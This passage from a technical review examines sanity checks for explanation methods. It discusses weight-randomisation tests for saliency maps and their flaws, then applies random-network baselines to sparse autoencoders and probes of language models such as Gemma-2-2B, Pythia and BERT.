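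The maps had almost no correlation with the raw input. But the Integrated Gradients ranking of the 166 fields resembled a ranking by the size of their input values, so Lucatelli and colleagues also removed each field in turn and measured how much the forecast changed. The changes matched the Integrated Gradients ranking better than the ranking by size, which suggests that the explanation didn't just reflect large input values.

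Lucatelli and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients does better here than in earlier work. The difference is smaller than it seems, because on photographs the method also responded strongly to random weights when the measure accounted for sign. The weather data also lack the large areas of zeros that preserve the digit's shape in images of digits. The baseline input is the long-term average of each field, so a score is zero only where the weather is exactly average or the forecast doesn't depend on it.

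## Why random maps pass the weight test and useful methods can fail it

An explainer that fills every map with fresh random numbers gets the best possible result on the parameter randomisation test, or weight test, even though its maps contain no information about the network. Its maps for the trained and the randomised network are independent, so their correlation is about zero.

An edge detector also ignores the network, but it fails the weight test because it returns the same map both times. A random explainer that keeps one map per image fails for the same reason. The test therefore detects an explainer that ignores the network only if its map stays the same.

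Running the explainer twice on the same trained network shows how much its maps vary from run to run. If those two maps differ as much as the maps from the trained and randomised networks do, the weights aren't the cause of the difference. This control misses noise that repeats on every run. A gradient map, for example, is the same each time, but in deep networks with ReLUs its values can jump almost at random from pixel to pixel.

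### How noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test rewards this second kind of noise too. Their main example is SSIM. For matching patches in two maps A and B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For each patch, μ is the mean score, σ² is the variance and σ_AB is the covariance between the maps. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that if the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected size of the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is between pure noise and any other map.

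For scores between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. Suppose two patches have the same mean and a variance of 0.04 each. Their SSIM is 0.01 if they are uncorrelated and 0.51 if their correlation is 0.5.

Adding noise can therefore improve a good explainer's result on the weight test. Suppose an explainer's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.6, because both networks respond to some of the same pixels. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, doubles the variance and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The explainer now seems more sensitive to the weights, but the noise has only made its maps harder to read.

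According to Binder and colleagues, this explains why some gradient-based methods do so well on the test. The noise is strongest in gradient and gradient-times-input maps and weaker in Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average over several inputs. Rescaling the maps doesn't solve the problem, because a covariance of zero stays zero when divided by a constant.

### What a faithful explanation should keep

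Another objection is that the cascading version of the test leaves the network's lower layers trained for most of the steps. Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful explainer must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar.

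They illustrated this with VGG-16 by keeping the network unchanged up to layer 12 and randomising the rest five times. Explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) kept much of their structure. The outline of a fish and the features of a face still stood out, while a lake surface and an area of grass had little relevance, as before. The activations at layer 12 already showed a similar pattern.

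Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose every unit in one group is at least K times as active as any unit in another, and the next layer has random weights with a mean of zero. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit in that layer is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

½ − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(number of weak units / number of strong units)

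This probability is 6% with groups of equal size and K = 5, and 12% with four times as many weak units as strong ones. The theorem covers a single unit, so the evidence for whole networks is mainly experimental. The theorem carries over to explainers that give larger scores to larger contributions, such as gradient times input and Shapley values. Plain gradients instead measure the effect of a small change, and they may change more under randomisation partly for that reason.

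Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP explanation hardly changed, because most of it came through the skip connection. An explainer that produced a completely different map would have been misleading, since the network was still doing much the same thing. Testers can spot such cases by reporting the size of the change in the network's output as well as in the maps.

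### Disagreement with removal-based scores

Binder and colleagues began with two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the weight test, but it and several versions of LRP did substantially better than those three on a removal test. For the removal test, the researchers blurred the 30 patches with the highest average scores in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one patch at a time, and measured how far the prediction fell.

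Guided Backpropagation's good score doesn't prove that it is the better explanation method, because it highlights edges, and blurring changes a patch full of edges much more than a patch of clear sky. An edge detector might have scored well for the same reason, but the comparison didn't include one. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal, so removal-based tests also give conflicting results.

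Both rankings could be right about different things. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely differ between classes, so they can't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another. They can still highlight pixels that affect the prediction, especially when the image contains only one object.

Binder and colleagues accept that removal-based scores are imperfect because they use damaged images. But these scores at least measure something about the trained model, whereas the weight test uses a network with random upper layers, which nobody would deploy. They recommend using the weight test only to decide whether an explanation responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest ignoring pixels to which the lower layers don't respond and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both changes would make the comparison fairer, but the details would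 depend on the network's design.

### Averaging out the noise

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the weight test, which they call MPRT (model parameter randomisation test). Smooth MPRT makes N noisy copies of the input, explains each copy and averages the maps before comparing them:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σ eᵢ , (1/N) Σ êᵢ )

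Here eᵢ is the trained network's map for copy i, êᵢ is the randomised network's map for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A lower q means greater sensitivity to the weights. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because the results changed little with more copies.

In the earlier example, noise lowered the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3. If the noise is independent across copies, averaging 50 copies divides the noise variance by 50 and raises the correlation to 0.59.

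In real networks, averaging mainly affected gradient-based methods. On ImageNet photographs, it raised their SSIM strongly but barely affected Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods. These experiments randomised the network from the input upwards, so they avoid most of the problem of trained lower layers.

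The random explainer also passes Smooth MPRT, because the average of 50 fresh noise maps is another noise map, and its correlation with any other map is still about zero. Averaging helps only if there is a stable pattern beneath the noise. It also requires 50 times as many explanations and removes noise that people would see when using the explainer.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

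Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes after all the weights have become random. Hedström and colleagues sort the map's scores into B bins and calculate the entropy, where p_b is the share of scores in bin b:

ξ = −Σ p_b log p_b

The result is the relative increase from the trained network's map e to the randomised network's map ê:

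q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Suppose there are four bins. In the trained network's map, 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, so the entropy is 0.33. In the randomised network's map, the scores are spread evenly over all four bins, so the entropy is 1.39. This gives q = 3.3. A random explainer or an edge detector produces maps with about the same entropy for both networks, so its q is near zero.

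This fixes the problem with random maps, but the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. Suppose the trained network's map highlights a dog's face and the randomised network's map highlights an equally large piece of sky. The map has changed completely, but q is zero. Shuffling the pixels of both maps wouldn't change q either. The test also assumes that a network with random weights has a more complex explanation, which isn't necessarily true for every explainer.

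Hedström and colleagues compared ten explainers and a random one on two ImageNet networks and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No explainer was best in every setting. Guided Backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the usual result. The random explainer ranked lower than on the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP ranked below it by small margins.

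They also scored the reliability of the three tests from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after tiny changes to the inputs or weights, and clearly different ones after disruptive changes. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of explainers, the two repairs, smooth MPRT and efficient MPRT, each scored higher than the original test in 12, and at least one of them did in all 16. But the averages were close, at 0.61 for the original, 0.62 for smooth MPRT and 0.65 for efficient MPRT, and many of the individual differences were within the variation between runs. The repairs are modest improvements, and efficient MPRT measures a different property from the original.

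### Signs and pictures

Researchers criticised the weight test before its best-known version appeared. In the early workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that trained and random networks produced similar explanations. They suspected that low-level features dominated the explanations and that a network's architecture largely determines those features, even without training.

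Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to that paper, objected that the comparison had dropped the scores' plus and minus signs. When they kept the signs, Integrated Gradients passed. They also showed its maps for MNIST digits as the layers became random, with the sum of the raw scores below each map. This sum approximates the difference between the network's output for the digit and its output for a black image, so it can show a change that isn't visible in the picture. For example, if the scores added up to 12 for the trained network and 0.1 for the random one, the two pictures might still look equally strong if software scaled each map to its own brightest pixel.

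The objection is convincing against the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights, and in later tests by Adebayo and colleagues the signed correlation also fell to zero. But it doesn't help someone who sees only a picture without signs. Signed correlation can also make a method that ignores the network appear to depend on it. An edge detector that gave each pixel a random sign would have a signed correlation of zero, although it would still draw the same outlines.

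Scaling each map by its lowest and highest scores is also a weakness, because one extreme pixel can make the rest of the map look flat. Binder and colleagues instead divide the scores by the square root of their mean square, which uses every pixel and keeps each score's sign.

### Tasks that make different networks look alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks used in the original tests confound the results. Maps from two networks may be similar because of the task, even if the explainer depends on the weights. Their experiments on simple custom tasks suggest that some of the original conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the explainers.

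A useful method could fail the weight test on MNIST because the digit is the only thing in the image, so a trained network and a random one both respond mainly to its strokes. A correct explanation of either network would outline the digit. A more informative task would put two digits side by side and make the label depend only on the left one. A well-trained network would mostly ignore the right digit, while a random network would respond to both. If an explainer still gave similar maps for the two networks, the task could no longer be the reason.

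Comparing explainers with guessing on a simple benchmark causes a similar problem. In the pointing game, for example, any guess hits an object that fills the frame. More images of the same kind don't help in either case.

Confounding weakens the case against a method that fails the weight test, but it can't explain every failure. The mathematical results on Guided Backpropagation and other modified backward rules follow from how these methods pass scores through a network, so an easy task isn't the only reason their maps stay the same when the weights are randomized.

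### How the similarity measure decides the verdict

Angelakis tested a medical-image classifier whose maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963. But their top patches overlapped only about as much as expected by chance, and their rank correlation was negative.

The maps consist of 196 positive scores that add up to 1. For two unrelated maps with positive scores, the cosine similarity is about

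1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. If the scores typically differ from the mean by 20%, unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Even uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 would give 0.75. A cosine of 0.963 therefore doesn't require any agreement about which patches matter.

Two other methods in the study, RISE and a method based on attention and gradients, had cosine similarities close to 1 after randomisation, but their rankings and top patches changed much more. The attention-based method also had the best deletion and insertion scores, at 0.279 and 0.423, well ahead of random maps. Angelakis advises caution about these strong results. The randomisation check used only four images from each of seven datasets.

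Correlation and SSIM can also contradict each other. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a network into two parts that have only non-negative weights and whose difference gives the original output. SplitLRP is LRP applied to these two parts. They randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps in three ways:

| Explainer | Spearman correlation, signed | Histograms of gradients | SSIM |
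|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.471 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |

According to SSIM, SplitLRP depends more on the last three layers than Integrated Gradients does, but according to the other two measures, its maps hardly changed. SSIM can fall even when the scores keep the same order. For example, squaring every score in a map of values between 0 and 1 darkens the map and lowers the SSIM, but the Spearman correlation stays at 1. The new weights probably had a similar effect on SplitLRP, changing the sizes of the scores but not which pixels ranked highest.

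Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's insensitivity to the non-negative weights. This fits Sixt and colleagues' proof that repeatedly multiplying by non-negative matrices erases information from later layers. Yet SplitLRP at layer 7 scored 85.7% in the pointing game, compared with 45.8% for a random explainer. It also beat the random explainer on a removal-based score.

Other features of a map can raise or lower the similarity for reasons unrelated to the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared maps from several kinds of image network before and after randomising nearly all the weights. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the edge patterns in the maps had a correlation of about 0.86 on two networks, while the rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.26. Both methods divide the image into patches by colour before they run the network, so the patch outlines are the same in both maps.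 On a third network, the output after randomisation no longer depended on the patches, so the maps were blank and the paper counted their similarity as zero.

Lower similarity isn't always better. Two unrelated maps would have a rank correlation near zero, but Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a correlation of −0.50 on ResNet-50. Its map partly reversed after the weights were randomized, so the original map still helps predict the new one.

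For most purposes, the best measure is the one that matches how people will use the explanation. If they will read only the top ten features, the overlap between the top-ten lists is a good choice. If the signs matter, the measure should keep them.

### What counts as a complete change

Two independently randomised networks provide a better reference than zero, as in Lucatelli and colleagues' test of a weather model. *Playing the Network Backward* uses this reference for a different quantity. The paper treats an explanation as a set of paths from the output back to the input, each with a probability, and the map shows only where the paths end. The distance between two sets of paths P and Q is

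H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path) × Q(path)))

The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share no paths. In five of six settings, two random copies of the same network averaged slightly below 1, between 0.94 and 0.97, because some paths stop early in both copies. A distance of 0.95 between a trained and a random network can therefore mean a complete change.

As more layers became random, the distance between the trained and randomised networks levelled off near this reference, but some of the maps still looked alike. On a vision transformer, the maps from one of the paper's own methods kept a rank correlation of 0.45. The paths had changed, but much of the change disappeared when the method turned them into a map. The paper accepts that the map still fails the weight test, and users will normally see only the map.

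The randomised copies in these experiments kept their trained normalisation layers, and the transformer also kept some of its trained attention weights, so part of the remaining similarity may come from training.

For a similarity measure, the correction works in the same way as the chance-corrected score. If s is the similarity between maps from the trained and a random network, and r is the similarity between maps from two random networks, the corrected similarity is

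(s − r) / (1 − r)

With s = 0.45 and r = 0.40, the value is 0.08, so almost all of the similarity would be there without training. A negative value means that the trained network's map is less similar to a random network's map than two random networks' maps are to each other.

### Combining the two checks

Someone who runs both checks should compare the benchmark score with that of the best uninformed explainer available. They should also compare how much the maps change when the weights are randomized with how much maps differ between two random networks. Repeating the explanation on the trained network then shows whether randomness in the explanation method could have caused the change.

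An explainer can pass both checks for unrelated reasons. Suppose its map is brightest in the centre and contains noise that depends on the weights. The bright centre would earn points in the pointing game, and the noise would change when the weights did. A researcher can detect this by scoring the randomised network's maps on the same benchmark. If they do as well as the trained network's maps, the learned weights didn't produce the score.

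| Better than an uninformed explainer? | Changes with the weights? | What one can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explainer depends on the weights and finds more correct answers than a guess. Individual explanations may still be wrong. | Grad-CAM in the pointing game |
| Yes | No | Patterns in the inputs, or layers that stayed trained, may have produced the score. The explanation can't show what the randomised layers had learned. | SplitLRP after randomisation of the last three layers |
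| No | Yes | The explainer may produce noise, or it may correctly describe something the benchmark counts as wrong. | Fresh random maps; LIME highlighting snow when the benchmark expects the husky |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the explainer describes the model. A benchmark with no room for improvement and a task that makes all networks look alike could still hide a good one. | A random map drawn once per image and reused |

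## Running the same checks on explanations of language models' internal features

Researchers also explain language models through their activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at every layer. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The entries of z are called latents, and almost all of them are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, which adds up one direction for each active latent. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active latents. One SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B uses 73,728 latents to describe 2,304 activations, with about 160 latents active at a time. Researchers label a latent based on the texts that activate it, for instance "expressions of future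 deadlines".

Both checks also apply to these explanations. Comparing an SAE with one that has random parts corresponds to comparing an explainer with guessing. Training an SAE on a language model with random weights corresponds to the weight test for saliency maps.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines that have random or nearly random parts. They trained every version on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B.

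They scored the results in three ways. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from its most activating texts, and a second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate it. Half of the new texts activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.50. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with some concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and classifies new texts using that latent alone. Guessing again scores 0.50. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model answers that Paris is in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French.

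Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each score. The table shows one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

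| Version | Random part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Decoder directions stay close to random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | Decoder directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | Encoder, which decides when latents are active | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

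No baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The Frozen Decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse.

Across all layers, two SAE designs and five frozen variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The other comparisons are weak evidence of a tie, because each version had only three runs. For example, the probing gap between 0.692 and 0.721 is about 1.7 standard errors.

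*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much such scores vary when the SAE stays the same. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, two single scores had to be about 0.035 apart on this kind of probing, or 0.016 apart on interpretability, to differ reliably. By that standard, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, although the two studies used different set-ups. Chanin also found that two other scores from the same benchmark suite fell during training, so they could rank an untrained SAE above a trained one.

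### What the baselines can still learn

All three baselines take the trained model's activations as input, and each has a part that is trained on them, so none is strictly an uninformed explainer. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, so it isn't a random baseline for these two scores.

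The Frozen Encoder is the better control here, and it does clearly worse than the trained SAE. Its chance-corrected probing score is 0.28, compared with 0.44 for the SAE, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Its probing score is still better than guessing, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and probing selects the best one.

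The Soft-Frozen Decoder can still learn, because its encoder is trained freely and each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can be useful without reaching it. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, which is enough to raise a latent's similarity to a feature from about 0 to 0.6. With a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.3, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The baseline therefore shows that an SAE can score well with imprecise directions, but not that random directions are enough.

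In causal editing, too, a method can score well above zero without working. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One baseline on Llama-3-8B reproduced none of the variance and performed at chance on the probing test, yet it scored 0.485. A tie on those layers is weak evidence about the baselines, because the trained SAEs scored barely higher than an edit that does nothing would. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative, because the trained SAE scored 0.72 there.

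Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing its results with theirs on each score separately.

A trained SAE does outperform a random one on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents and sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better at finding matching items in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the original activations.

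### Good reconstruction without the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from features they had chosen. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered more and was also the best design on a second synthetic benchmark with correlated features. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

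Reconstruction is weak evidence. For example, any two directions that aren't parallel can reproduce every point on a flat surface, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which two generated the points. Requiring few active latents narrows the choice, but usually not by enough in these experiments.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had a trained version and three random versions. The first random version had the model's weights from before training, and the second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent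 tokens as they enter the model). As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then judged whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the AUROC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models.

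This result shows that the interpretability score can't detect the loss of everything the model has learned, but not that the SAEs described the random networks wrongly. A random network still passes on information about its input, as a simplified model by Heap and colleagues illustrates. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, few of them active, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same sparse features remain, in new directions, and an SAE may find them.

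Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. A latent that responds only to the token "span" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where most latents responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract feature, because the noise control had high entropy too.

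In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters gave a similar explanation for the matching scores. They said latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and random networks have plenty of them. One commenter cited a 2023 test in which the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues say only that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found interesting features. They also replaced the paper's earlier, broader title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

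Training an SAE again from a different random start may reveal a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability score misses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 model, but their features didn't recur after retraining. Many features fail to recur even when the model is trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of the features were shared between such runs for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

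Other methods for finding features can pass the weight test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its search found no coherent features in random versions of three language models.

### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

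The paper produces a similar result with a BERT model whose weights are all random. It averages the model's activations over the tokens in each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some components of these averages correlate with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a label from the activations, predicts the sentiment better than guessing. The individual correlations would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, but a probe can beat guessing by a wide margin even on a random network.

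The proposed remedy, in the paper's Appendix A, is to compare the result with random networks instead of with guessing. The same analysis runs on many copies of the model with new random weights, and the p-value comes from the formula that ICE uses for random word sets. The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
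|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT | Every layer was much better than guessing | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | The middle layers had the highest accuracy | Only the middle layers were significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of place names, Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings were far better than guessing | The final layers were clearly better |

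In the place-name test, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Comparing the trained model with guessing would have made its layers appear to add information that was already in the embeddings.

BERT may still have information about sentiment despite the sentiment result. A random network preserves enough about the words for a probe to detect "awful" or "wonderful", so the test measures only what the trained layers add. BERT's advantage over random networks also grew in the later layers, though it wasn't significant. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would need at least 239 random networks, so no layer could pass with only 100.

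Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained model to see what later training added. The paper recommends that researchers state which comparison they used, because each tests something different.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar because an explanation can beat every random network and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained model equally well. The paper calls this problem non-identifiability.

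Its worked example is a model with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which no comparison with random networks would break.

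A different intervention distinguishes the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model's output becomes 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0 because it ignores A, so it is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

The low overlap between SAEs trained from different random starts is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because the two SAEs could also have learned different parts of a larger set of real features.

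Attribution methods can agree with one another and still be poor guides to how much each feature affects the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score SAE latents in GPT-2 Small for their importance to a sentiment probe. They then changed each latent and measured how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". With a small neural network as the probe, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured shifts. Part of this mismatch may arise because the attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure changes in GPT-2's output.

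### Objections to the statistical view

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, state how uncertain they are, and compare them with suitable random models. It discusses five alternative views.

One objection is that better methods will fix these failures without a general statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical. A better method may still be possible, but researchers would need a statistical comparison of this kind to recognise it.

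Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. The paper accepts that this may be true, but researchers then need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. Others would choose between rivals by simplicity. That often helps, but in the example with two copies of X, {A} and {B} are equally simple.

Another view is that explanations are descriptive statistics, not causal claims. That fits a statement such as "these activations predict sentiment", but not "this component computes sentiment", which implies that changing the component would change the result.

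Finally, engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful, for example in finding a model's errors. The paper is sympathetic to this view but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. If engineers found just as many errors with explanations from a random network, the trained model's explanations would not be the reason for their success. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.
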